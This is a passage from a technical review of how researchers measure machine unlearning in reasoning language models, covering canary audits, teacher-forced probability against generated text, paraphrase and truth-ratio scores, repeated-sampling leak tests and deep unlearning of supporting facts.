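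R²MU's collapse may also depend on the model and the settings. Maccoby and Wang used the trained model that Yoon and colleagues released. When Li, Chen and Ding tested that model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got every problem wrong, although the model it came from got 62% right. They trained a replacement that kept its mathematical ability, then applied R²MU to it. For 20 authors, reasoning forgetting was only 0.57, and the unlearned model still solved 57% of the mathematics problems.

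Li, Chen and Ding also chose their own training settings for R²MU and still describe some of its output as gibberish, so the damaged starting model may not be the main cause. Maccoby and Wang found a 91% collapse rate in a second model, which they trained themselves with the original recipe. These results show that R²MU can destroy a model's reasoning about the forget set, but not that it always does.

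### When a false answer counts as forgetting

After gradient ascent, models usually invented facts. Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure. Maccoby and Wang treat it as one, and so does *GUARD*. Li, Chen and Ding instead train the model to invent a new answer and a chain of thought that leads to it, because they argue that constant refusals would reveal which information had been removed. Their model learns, for example, to name Shun-Lin Kao instead of Wei-Jun Chen when asked for an author born in Taipei on a particular date.

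Either response can be right for a given product, but neither shows what information the model retains. A model could name Kao because it has lost the link to Chen, or because it retains the link but has learned not to name Chen in this context.

Li, Chen and Ding's tests using questions about real people also separate forgetting in the answer from forgetting in the reasoning. The researchers selected 260 questions about public figures that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model could already answer, and used half of them as the forget set. Training the model to refuse only in its answers cut accuracy on that set from 80% to 5%, but the judge's average leak score for the reasoning fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. Accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to retain also fell, from 79% to 10%, so the model had mostly learned to refuse questions of this kind.

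### Judges, thresholds and prompts

A model judge can recognise a paraphrase, but its errors are hard to see in an average score. Maccoby and Wang had GPT-4o judge 100 responses that Claude had already judged. GPT-4o chose the same category as Claude for 94% of the answers, and the two judges' scores for the reasoning differed by an average of 0.08. But the sample was drawn evenly from six methods and included R²MU's nonsense and REDaCT's standard refusals, which are easy to classify. The judges may agree less often on subtle leaks.

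A leak detector and the judge evaluating it could also make the same mistake. Maccoby and Wang trained REDaCT's leak detector on labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used the same model to judge the results. If Claude overlooks a kind of hint, the detector may learn to miss it too, and the evaluation may not catch the leak. Human ratings are a better check. In *GUARD*, a judge and human annotators agreed on whether the reasoning and answer were free of leaks for 46 of 50 responses. If judges in other studies make errors at a similar rate, the difference between reasoning scores of 0.98 and 1.00 means very little.

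Any yes-or-no verdict also needs a threshold. REDaCT's detector flags a sentence when its estimated probability of a leak is above 0.5. Maccoby and Wang found that a lower threshold made the system interfere with harmless reasoning, while one above 0.9 let many leaks through. They could choose a value because they had labelled examples of leaks. R-TOFU's similarity scores have no natural cut-off. A cut-off that works for one author's biography may not work for a definition of refraction, because a model that had forgotten the definition would still use many of the same words.

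The result also depends on the prompt. *GUARD* describes a method that trains a model to reason its way to a refusal. When the researchers reworded the questions, the method's answer-forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.80, and its text-quality score fell from 0.85 to 0.78. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found with six unlearning methods that questions requiring several facts can draw out unlearned knowledge that direct questions don't.

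Maccoby and Wang used greedy decoding, as did Li, Chen and Ding, and this gives one response per prompt. If a fact the model was meant to forget is now its second most likely answer, the fact will never appear in such a test, but it may appear when software samples tokens according to their probabilities, as most chatbots do. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that forgotten content reliably returned under ordinary sampling, even in models that had passed a greedy test.

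## Cases where probability and generated text disagree

After unlearning, a model may stop generating a text but still give it almost as high a probability as before. Two studies from 2026 found this pattern, one with memorised facts about invented authors and the other with solutions to mathematics problems. Probability tests and generation tests can disagree because they treat a model's mistakes differently.

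### How one wrong token derails a copy

Teacher forcing corrects each mistake before the next token, whereas a model that writes freely has to continue from its mistakes.

Suppose a model's first choice for the next token is correct for 96% of the tokens in a passage when it is given the correct preceding text. Researchers call this share the top-1 match. If each token has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the model will reproduce a 20-token passage without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰).

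*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the probability of copying L tokens exactly as about (1 − ε)^L, where ε is the error rate per token. With an error rate of 1%, a model has only a 13% chance of copying 200 tokens exactly. The paper points out that a model can fail this way even if it has learned to predict the next token almost perfectly. In that case, software that detects mistakes and backtracks might still recover the right text. A failed recitation is therefore weak evidence that unlearning has removed a passage.

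The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but greedy decoding allows a more exact rule. Under greedy decoding, a model reproduces a passage only if every token is its first choice under teacher forcing, because free writing and teacher forcing give the model the same text until the first mistake. For example, if a model misses 80 of the 2,000 tokens in 100 passages of 20 tokens each, its top-1 match is 96%. It copies only 20 passages correctly if the misses fall in 80 different passages, but 96 if they fill four passages completely.

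Misses probably aren't spread evenly within a passage either. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most errors occur at 5% to 10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, while grammar and context make the others easy to predict. In a 20-token step with two such words, a 4% average error rate could mean a 40% error rate on each of the two and none elsewhere. The chance of an exact copy would be 36%, not far below the 44% expected if errors were spread evenly, but every mistake would change the claim. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the text after such a mistake to be fluent and consistent with it. Their model combines other researchers' findings, and they have not measured its error rates on a single benchmark.

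A model fails a test for exact copying at its first mistake, but it may still produce the content later in the text, depending on how it continues. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns. When the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier turns, ordinary models made more mistakes in later ones, but reasoning models were largely unaffected. Reasoning models may therefore be more likely than ordinary models to recover an unlearned fact after a wrong start.

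Teacher forcing can also make a model look more capable than it is, because the supplied text reveals what comes next. Bachmann and Nagarajan show this with a graph in which several paths lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all the connections and names a goal, and the model has to write the path to the goal. Only the first move is difficult. Once the software supplies it, the model can copy each later point from the list. With five paths of ten points each, a model that guesses the first move and copies the rest would have a top-1 match of 92%, but it would find the right path on its own only 20% of the time.

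Ordinary sentences also contain tokens that are easy to predict. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) uses a nine-token excerpt from a TOFU answer about an invented author's parents, a florist and a game developer. After unlearning, the model has lost both facts and no longer predicts "florist", "game" or "developer". Its top-1 match is still 67% because it predicts the other six tokens correctly.

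Shkabrii and colleagues therefore compare the score with a guessing baseline, which is how often the model's predictions would match tokens drawn at random from the forget set. On TOFU the baseline is only about 1%, so guessing accounts for very little of the 67%. But the baseline ignores context, and any competent model can predict "was" from the grammar of the sentence. The score of a model that had never seen the text would be a better comparison.

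### The canary audit

Li and colleagues ran both kinds of test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They first trained it to memorise the biographies of 60 invented authors, restating each biography in its reasoning section and then giving it as the answer. Each author has a distinctive phrase, called a canary because its appearance in the output reveals memorised text. They then applied negative preference optimisation to the answers only.

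Each test prompt gave the first six words of a canary, for example "Complete this sentence about Zephyr Okonkwo: The Crimson Tide of Calabar was". Software then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for the whole canary.

| Unlearning updates | Answers with the whole phrase | Reasoning sections with the whole phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
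| 800 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 1,600 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

After 1,600 updates, the phrase appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer for 14 of the 60 authors. In 12 of these, the answer repeated the six words from the prompt and stopped. For Okonkwo, the reasoning still included a birthplace, a date of birth and the prize the novel won. Unlearning seems to have taught the model to end these answers early rather than to forget the facts.

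Li and colleagues also measured the canary's probability by replacing the model's reasoning with a fixed text, starting the answer with the canary's first six words, and scoring the rest with teacher forcing. The fixed text was either empty or one of two short openings that didn't contain the canary, such as "Completing a fact about" followed by the author's name. They ran the exact-reproduction test with the same fixed texts.

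The average log-probability per token was between −0.02 and 0 before unlearning. Efficacy is the relative fall in the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it can be calculated from the change in that average. Li and colleagues don't calculate efficacy, so the last column was calculated from their figures.

| Reasoning supplied | Exact reproduction | Top-1 match | Log-probability per token | Efficacy |
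|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Completing a fact I know about [author]:" | 0.37 | 0.96 | −0.25 | about 21% |
| "Completing a fact about [author]." | 0.37 | 0.96 | −0.24 | about 21% |
| None | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.88 | about 58% |

These conversions use the average over all 60 authors. If the loss varied between authors, the average of their separate efficacies would be somewhat lower.

The fair comparison for a top-1 match of 0.96 is 0.37, not the 0.60 in the earlier table, because the model reached 0.60 after writing its own reasoning. Li and colleagues did not measure the canary's probability after that reasoning.

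Early stopping could explain most of the difference between 0.96 and 0.37. If the model's top prediction after the six supplied words is to end its answer, it misses the first token of the continuation. Teacher forcing then supplies that token, and the model may predict all the others correctly. If this happens for the 63% of authors whose canary the model failed to reproduce, and each continuation has 16 tokens, the top-1 match would be 1 − 0.63/16, or 0.96.

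A length of about 16 tokens is plausible. Answers that contained the canary averaged 94 characters, while answers for the 14 authors averaged 36. But Li and colleagues examined early stopping only in answers that followed the model's own reasoning, so early stopping may have been less common with the fixed texts. The exact-reproduction test was also stricter because the answer had to repeat the six opening words as well as finish the phrase.

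Efficacy rose from 21% to 58% when the researchers removed a few words of supplied reasoning, although the parameters and the scored text stayed the same. An efficacy figure therefore applies to a text in one context and might be very different in another.

### Why the audit doesn't settle what the model retains

Li and colleagues warn that their teacher-forced scores are not evidence of retention. They supplied the first six words and didn't test how well the model predicted a canary after another author's opening words or after shuffled ones. Without these baselines, it is unclear how much of the 0.96 comes from memory rather than from grammar and the supplied text.

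The exact reproductions are better evidence of retention than the average scores. A model that had never encountered these authors would be very unlikely to complete an invented, distinctive phrase word for word. When given a short fixed opening, the unlearned model still did so for 22 of the 60 authors. Its parameters probably still held those phrases, though testing a model that had never seen them would strengthen this evidence.

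A second training run with a different random seed gave a different pattern. When the model wrote its own reasoning, 68% of its answers contained the canary. When the fixed texts replaced that reasoning, 98% to 100% did, and the top-1 match was at least 0.997. The answers after normal reasoning suggested partial forgetting, but the teacher-forced score correctly showed that the model could still complete nearly every phrase.

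For another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the disagreement came from the software that reads the output. Unlearning had no measurable effect on this model's answers, which always contained the canary, and the top-1 match stayed above 0.998. But the software found the canary in only 8% of the reasoning sections, because on at least 60% of the prompts the model left out the marker that closes the section. When the marker was missing, the software treated the whole response as the answer and recorded the reasoning as empty.

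This made the gap between reasoning and answers −0.92. Li and colleagues calculated that the opposite rule, which treats the whole response as reasoning, would make the gap +0.92 for the same output. They found no principled reason to prefer either rule. Researchers who see a high rate of missing markers should therefore check the raw text before they interpret a leak rate.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's reasoning merely repeated the format it had learned in training. They trained a version of the Qwen model to write only "I recall this author" as its reasoning. This version showed no gap of the original kind, which fits that explanation. But they ran unlearning on it for only 100 updates, and at that stage the original version had no gap either.

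The unlearning also damaged the model's general knowledge. After 1,600 updates, the number of correct answers to 60 ordinary questions, such as those about capitals and chemical symbols, had fallen from 43 to 28. When asked to name the largest mammal, the model gave the name of an invented author. It may therefore have failed to produce some canaries because of this general damage rather than because it had lost those particular phrases.

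### Mathematics problems the model stopped solving

In the canary audit, the test and the score concerned the same phrase, but in mathematics a model can reach the right answer through many solutions. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, measured how unlearning changed both a model's answers and the probability of a reference solution.

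They first trained Qwen2.5-Math, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. The forget set came from the counting and probability, geometry, and number theory categories of MATH, a harder benchmark. They tested forgetting on 150 problems from those categories and checked for wider damage on 200 other MATH problems and 256 GSM8K problems.

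Zhou and colleagues' method, MAST, limits unlearning to part of the network. It ranks the 112 matrices in the model's attention blocks by how much reinforcement learning changed them, how far that change lay outside the original model's main directions, and how closely it lined up with the unlearning gradient. It then runs gradient ascent on only the top 96. For comparison, they also ran the same number of updates at the same learning rate on all the model's parameters.

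| | Before unlearning | MAST | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the target categories, of 150 | 45 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct on other MATH problems, of 200 | 77 | 76 | 56 |
| Correct on GSM8K, of 256 | 188 | 190 | 172 |
| Change in the solution's log-probability per token | – | −0.0117 | −0.143 |
| Probability per token of the solution, relative to before | 1 | 0.988 | 0.867 |
| Change in the final answer's log-probability per token | – | +0.078 | +0.975 |
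| Probability per token of the final answer, relative to before | 1 | 1.08 | 2.65 |

The relative probabilities are the exponentials of the reported changes. On the scale that Tutek and colleagues use for reasoning steps, MAST had an efficacy of about 1% on the reference solutions, and full-parameter unlearning about 13%. After MAST, the model could no longer solve eight of the 45 problems it had solved before, but someone who saw only the 1% would probably conclude that MAST had done nothing. The model would even seem to have improved if it were judged only by the probability of the final answers.

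A small average change can have a large effect over a long solution. If a solution has 200 tokens, a fall of 0.0117 in log-probability per token lowers the probability of writing that exact solution by 90%. The model's chance of solving the problem may fall by less, since it may use another correct solution. Even so, an average change per token near zero is poor evidence that the model's behaviour will stay the same.

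Greedy decoding can also turn a tiny change in probability into a different solution. If two next steps have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a slight shift is enough to make the model choose the other one, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. Random shifts should sometimes help, but the model solved none of the 105 problems it had previously failed. The losses therefore look more like a directed effect of unlearning than random noise.

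The size of that effect is less certain. An exact paired test gives p = 0.0078 for eight losses and no gains, but Zhou and colleagues chose this setting after trying several learning rates and numbers of matrices on the same 150 problems. When they repeated it with two other seeds, the count fell to 37 in one run and only to 41 in the other.

It is also unclear what the model lost. At least some of the lost ability must have come from training before reinforcement learning, although the method's name suggests that it removes reasoning learned in that stage. The model solved 43 of the 150 problems before reinforcement learning, which added only two correct answers, and MAST then removed eight.

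The number of correct answers can also be a misleading measure of forgetting. At a slightly higher learning rate, full-parameter unlearning reduced correct answers in the target categories to 0 of 150, but the same model solved only 13 of the 256 GSM8K problems, so its general mathematical ability had collapsed.

### How an answer can become likelier but harder to reach

The final answers became more probable under teacher forcing, but the model reached fewer of them. Zhou and colleagues don't state exactly which text preceded the answer when they scored it, but they took the solution and the boxed answer from the same worked example, so the model had presumably just received the full reference solution.

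In that position, the model only needs to read off the result. Writing freely, it has to find a solution first. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, who are a different team, give the relationship between the two:

P(answer | question) = sum over all reasoning of P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

The teacher-forced score measures how likely the model is to give the answer after one particular piece of reasoning. It doesn't account for how likely the model is to write that reasoning, or for other ways to reach the answer.

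The probability of the right answer after a sound solution can rise while the accuracy of generated answers falls. In a made-up example, a model finds a sound solution 50% of the time before unlearning, and then gives the right answer with a probability of 0.90. When its reasoning is wrong, it still reaches the right answer 5% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 47.5% (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.05). After unlearning, it finds a sound solution only 35% of the time, but then gives the right answer with a probability of 0.97. If the 5% rate stays the same, its overall accuracy falls to about 37% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.05).

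In Tutek and colleagues' test, the model gives its direct answers without any written reasoning. A change in these answers need not match a change in the answer's probability after a reference solution, or in how often the model reaches that answer through its own written reasoning.

Research on models that process images and text supports the view that the reasoning largely determines the answer's probability. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that models became more confident in an answer as their reasoning approached it, even when it was wrong. In one example, a model's confidence that a length was 3 inches kept rising, although the correct value was 2 inches. Written reasoning often made the models more accurate, but it also made an answer's probability a worse guide to its correctness. Agreement between ten sampled answers remained a good guide.

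Welch and colleagues did not study unlearning, and the models they tested followed their own reasoning rather than a reference solution. Their results help explain why the answer's probability is a poor indicator of whether the model could find the solution, but not why unlearning raised that probability.

A side effect of gradient ascent may explain this. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves for a simplified model that when gradient ascent lowers the probability of one output, much of the lost probability moves to the output that was already the most likely. After a full reference solution, that output would often be the correct answer. This could explain the MAST results only if the effect carried over from the solution's tokens to the answer's tokens, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues did not test.

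For all eight problems that the model stopped solving, the solution had become less probable but the final answer had not. This is consistent with the model having become less likely to find a solution but still being able to get the final answer from one. The evidence would be stronger if the 37 problems that the model could still solve showed a different pattern, but the study doesn't report the probability changes for those problems separately. Sampling many solutions to each problem would be a more direct test, because it would show how often the model still finds a correct one.

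### What each combination can mean

A model can assign a text high probability without showing the corresponding behaviour, or continue to express a text's content after the text itself has become improbable. Yu and colleagues call the second case superficial forgetting when equivalent phrasings remain, and observed it with four of the six training orders in one experiment.

Even when probability and generated text both suggest that a model has forgotten something, the knowledge may remain. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a forum post about hundreds of small experiments, reports that almost all the methods tested made the forget set improbable, but further training usually restored the lost accuracy almost immediately. *Leak@k* found that repeated sampling can also bring content back. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026)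 points out that a refusal can conceal intact knowledge in models that process images as well as text.

In the table, "high" and "low" are relative to the model before unlearning. No study has established a cut-off between them, and the canary audit shows that the same model parameters can give results on either side of a cut-off, depending on the preceding text.

| Probability of the original text | Content in the generated text | Possible explanations |
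|---|---|---|
| High | Present | Unlearning had little effect, or the model can copy or work out the content from the prompt |
| High | Absent | An early mistake led the model elsewhere, it learned to stop or refuse, it no longer finds the reasoning that leads to the content, or the software misread the output |
| Low | Present | The model uses other words, reaches the content by another route, or finds the original wording unlikely only in the context where researchers scored it |
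| Low | Absent | The model lost the content, it still holds content that sampling or further training could bring back, or unlearning damaged its ability to write about the subject at all |

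## Paraphrases, repeated sampling and other routes to the same conclusion

Sequence probability covers one wording of a reasoning step, but a model can express the same content in many ways. Suppose that a model starts its answer to the refraction question with "Refract means to bend light" 40% of the time, and with some paraphrase of that sentence 30% of the time. Unlearning then changes the figures as follows:

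| First sentence | Probability before | Probability after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.40 | 0.05 | −88% |
| Any paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.60 | +100% |
| The content in any wording | 0.70 | 0.65 | −7% |

The original sentence has almost disappeared, but the model is nearly as likely as before to state its content.

We can add these figures because they are probabilities of whole sentences, and each response has only one first sentence. Length-normalised probabilities can't be added. If two six-token sentences have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, the geometric means of their token probabilities are 0.86 and 0.82, which add up to 1.68, more than the maximum probability of 1.

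Researchers can't list every paraphrase, but they can estimate the total probability of all paraphrases by sampling. If 130 of 200 sampled first sentences state that refraction bends light, the estimate is 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.03. This requires a way to decide which sentences count. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) uses a small language model, which is instructed to count a paraphrase or partial disclosure as a leak, but not a refusal or a clearly different fact.

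### Paraphrase probability and the truth ratio

A cheaper approach is to score one prepared paraphrase with teacher forcing. Paraphrase probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a reworded correct answer. The truth ratio, which Maini and colleagues introduced with TOFU, compares this with the scores of several wrong answers:

truth ratio = (average geometric mean of the wrong answers) / (geometric mean of the paraphrased correct answer)

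A low truth ratio means that the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to incorrect ones. If unlearning halves the geometric mean of the token probabilities in every answer about an author, paraphrase probability falls by half but the truth ratio stays the same. The ratio therefore helps distinguish the loss of a fact from a general loss of fluency about the subject.

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of paraphrased answers to 40 TOFU questions about two invented authors. After unlearning with six existing methods, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave these paraphrases an average probability of 9% to 17%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models still recall the answers.

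These percentages are weak evidence of that. They are presumably length-normalised, like the paper's other probabilities, and a geometric mean of 0.17 per token over 20 tokens means a whole-sentence probability below one in a thousand trillion. A model that had never seen the two authors gave the original answers a score of about 15% when the questions were reworded. The paper reports no such baseline for paraphrased answers, but it might well be similar.

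Both measures work less well on long reasoning. Suppose a correct 20-token passage and a false one differ in a single word, and the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 and the false word 0.001. The correct word is 900 times as likely, yet the truth ratio is 0.71. If the passages have 200 tokens, the ratio is 0.97, which looks like near-complete ignorance. A chain of thought can also spread a claim over several sentences or put its steps in another order, so one prepared paraphrase covers little of what the model might write. Some steps, such as a question posed within the reasoning, have no false version to compare.

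### PERMU and reworded questions

Wang, Jing and colleagues also designed an unlearning method, PERMU, to suppress paraphrases along with the original answer. It adds random noise to the model's representation of the words that matter most for recall, usually the subject's name. The model then can't retrieve the fact, and its predictions depend mostly on grammar. PERMU subtracts a tenth of the model's ordinary next-token probabilities from the noisy ones and trains the model to match the result. For a question about which sport Lionel Messi plays, this lowers the probability of both "soccer" and "football".

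On questions about ten authors, PERMU reduced the normalised probability of the original answers to 0.39, while 13 other methods left it between 0.79 and 0.98. When the researchers reworded the questions, the probability was 0.32 with PERMU and between 0.53 and 0.71 with the other methods. The other methods left the probability even higher on the original wording, so most of them had hardly unlearned the answers in the first place. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that existing methods generalise poorly to reworded questions.

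In one example, unlearning failed to generalise to a paraphrased question. After unlearning with a method called ULD, a model answered "travelogues" when researchers asked what the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was best known for. When they reworded the question, it gave the correct answer, French literature.

PERMU's own results depend on the measure. The word overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.35, slightly below the 0.40 of a model that had never trained on these authors. By this measure, PERMU removed everything the model had learned about them. But the probability of the original answers was 0.39 after PERMU, compared with 0.15 for the model that had never trained on these authors, which suggests that some of the learning remains.

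### Sampling many outputs

If a model leaks a fact in 5% of its sampled answers, a greedy test may miss it, but 50 independent samples have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of revealing it at least once. A single unlikely token can be enough to start a leak. In one example from *Leak@k*, once the first token of a forgotten answer was sampled, the model gave high probability to the tokens that followed.

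Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They sampled many answers to each question, counted those that contained the relevant keyword, and calculated an upper confidence limit on the chance that the next answer would leak the information. For 38% of the questions, this limit was above 10%, although greedy decoding suggested unlearning had succeeded.

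An upper limit on the leak rate depends heavily on the number of samples, so it is not an estimate of the rate itself. If no samples leak, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 14% after 20 samples and 0.3% after 1,024. The limit is well suited to certifying that leaks are rare, which is what the researchers wanted, but a high limit can also result from taking too few samples.

*Leak@k* measures how leakage grows with the number of attempts. Its score is the expected leakage of the most revealing answer among k samples. If each answer is scored only as leaking or not, this is the probability of at least one leak. The researchers drew 200 answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for each TOFU question about 20 authors, and used an entailment model to check whether each answer implied the correct one.

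| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

The second row greatly changes how we should read the others, because a model that knew nothing about these authors still produced an answer counted as correct for 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, and the entailment model may have wrongly accepted others. In another test, the question was which bus route would replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The correct answer, 669, appeared among 64 samples from a model that had never trained on the news article.

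Repeated sampling still reveals more than a single answer does. With one sample, NPO's score lies 31% of the way from the untrained model's score to the score before unlearning, and with 128 samples it lies 47% of the way. The leaks are also concentrated in certain questions. If every question had leaked at NPO's average rate of 0.206, eight samples would have revealed 84% of the answers rather than 48%.

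RULE, the method that *Leak@k* proposes, repeatedly samples answers from the model, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and unlearns again. This nearly eliminates leaks, which is valuable for privacy. But the resulting model scores far below the untrained model, which suggests that it has learned to avoid the correct answers rather than forgotten them.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many systems use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p at 0.2, this often leaves just one token, so the output is close to greedy decoding. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with more samples at this setting, even at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Raising p to 1 increased leakage even at a low temperature.

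The same approach would work for a reasoning step. Researchers could sample many chains of thought before and after unlearning and count how many state the step's content, with an irrelevant sentence as a control.

### Deducing a deleted fact

A model that no longer states a fact in any wording may still hold other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call it deep unlearning when the model loses enough of these supporting facts that nobody can deduce the target from what is left. Their example uses three facts about an invented family:

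- Target: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Supporting fact: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Supporting fact: Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

Under one rule, Y is X's child if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z. Forgetting the target therefore also requires losing one of the supporting facts, along with any other fact that restates it, such as "Xavier Ross's child is Wyatt Ross". The rule isn't strictly valid, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, but it would often lead to the right answer.

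Wu and colleagues trained four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then unlearned 55 of the relationships, one at a time. For each target relationship, they found several minimal sets of facts whose removal would make the relationship impossible to deduce. Recall is the share of facts the model lost from one of these sets, using the set with the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept.

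No method achieved 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result came from gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which had an accuracy of 0.77 when recall reached 0.8. The model lost almost a quarter of its other facts when it unlearned one family relationship. Deep unlearning is difficult partly because a single target can require removing more than ten facts.

Wei, Niu and colleagues applied the idea to real facts in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025). They asked unlearned models about facts related to each target, kept the ones the models affirmed with enough confidence, and had a judge model rate from 0 to 5 how well those facts supported the target. In most settings, unlearning appeared at least 20% less effective by this measure than when they asked about the target directly.

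The inferences vary in strength. One model became uncertain that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred from these two facts that the firm had created Brookfield Place, but it could have designed other buildings for the same owner.

### Confidence along supporting paths

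In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured how much unlearning weakens the routes to a fact. They call a chain of facts that together imply the target a supporting path. A path's confidence is that of its least certain fact, since the deduction needs all of them:

C(path) = the lowest confidence of any fact on the path

They measure confidence with multiple-choice questions that include "Unknown" as an option. A path scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact in the path wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in C, the path's confidence. For example, a model might be 95% confident about Camila's husband and 60% confident about Wyatt's father. If unlearning lowers these figures to 90% and 30% but both answers are still correct, C falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and the path scores 0.5. The overall score is averaged over paths and then over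 targets.

The researchers selected 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books for each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and compared three forget sets. The first contained only the targets. The second added every supporting fact they had found, for a total of more than 600 facts. The third contained the targets and a minimum cut, for a total of about 235 facts. Of all the sets of supporting facts whose removal breaks every known path, the minimum cut has the lowest total weight, where facts the model holds more confidently have higher weights.

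The table gives the results for NPO with an added retain term. The last column shows the share of answers about nearby but irrelevant facts that stayed the same.

| Model | Facts unlearned | Path score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |
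| Gemma | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Unlearning the minimum cut did much less damage than unlearning every supporting fact. Some of its advantage over unlearning the targets alone came from having more training examples. Expanding Qwen's targets-only set to the size of the minimum-cut set raised its score from 0.555 to 0.716, about half of the minimum cut's gain over the targets alone.

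Unlearning the targets alone already had a large effect on Qwen's supporting paths, with a score of 0.80 under plain gradient ascent. This may be because the targets support one another. The researchers chose the facts with the most supporting paths, and many of those facts probably concern the same families and friendships.

A model that no longer works can also get a perfect score, because wrong answers count as broken paths. Unlearning every supporting fact with gradient ascent gave Gemma a path score of 1.000, but none of its answers about nearby facts stayed the same and its score on a reasoning benchmark fell to zero.

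More importantly for reasoning steps, a path score doesn't show that the model uses the path. A person who extracts the facts can combine them, and so can a model that writes out its reasoning. A model that has to answer immediately may have both facts about Xavier Ross stored and still fail to connect Camila with Wyatt.

### When the answer survives the loss of a step

If the model still answers "eyeglasses" after the probability of "Refract means to bend light" has fallen by 90%, it may have another way to reach that answer, as Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggested for their largest model. For example, it may know that eyeglasses contain lenses and that lenses refract light. The unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model never used the definition.

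Wang, Jing and colleagues tested a similar situation with questions that depend on an unlearned fact. For example, a model might unlearn that Prince Charles's son is Prince William and then be asked for the birthday of Prince Charles's son. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Afterwards, the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.56 to 0.63 for the unlearned facts and 0.72 to 0.76 for the dependent questions. The dependent questions may have been easier even before unlearning, for which the paper gives no scores. But in a smaller model, the overlap for dependent questions was still 0.82 to 0.99 after unlearning, compared with 0.49 for a model never trained on the forget set. The smaller model may still have held the facts, or it may have linked the description "Prince Charles's son" directly to a date.

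To look for a second route, researchers could unlearn the step, the facts on the other route, and then both together:

| What the model unlearns | If it needs the step | If either route is enough | If it needs the other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step | Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| The other route | Answer stays | Answer stays | Answer changes |
| Both | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |

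Tutek and colleagues' test covers only the first row, in which a step with a backup looks the same as a step the model never needed. The full comparison requires finding the other route and making the model unlearn it without weakening the step. It also needs a control in which the model unlearns the same number of irrelevant sentences, since unlearning more text does more damage.

Even a clear result in the middle column wouldn't show which route the model took before unlearning. It might have used the definition of refraction every time, and used other facts about lenses only after unlearning. In that case, the written step was an accurate account of the original reasoning, even though losing it didn't change the answer.

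## Probing and patching a model's internal activations

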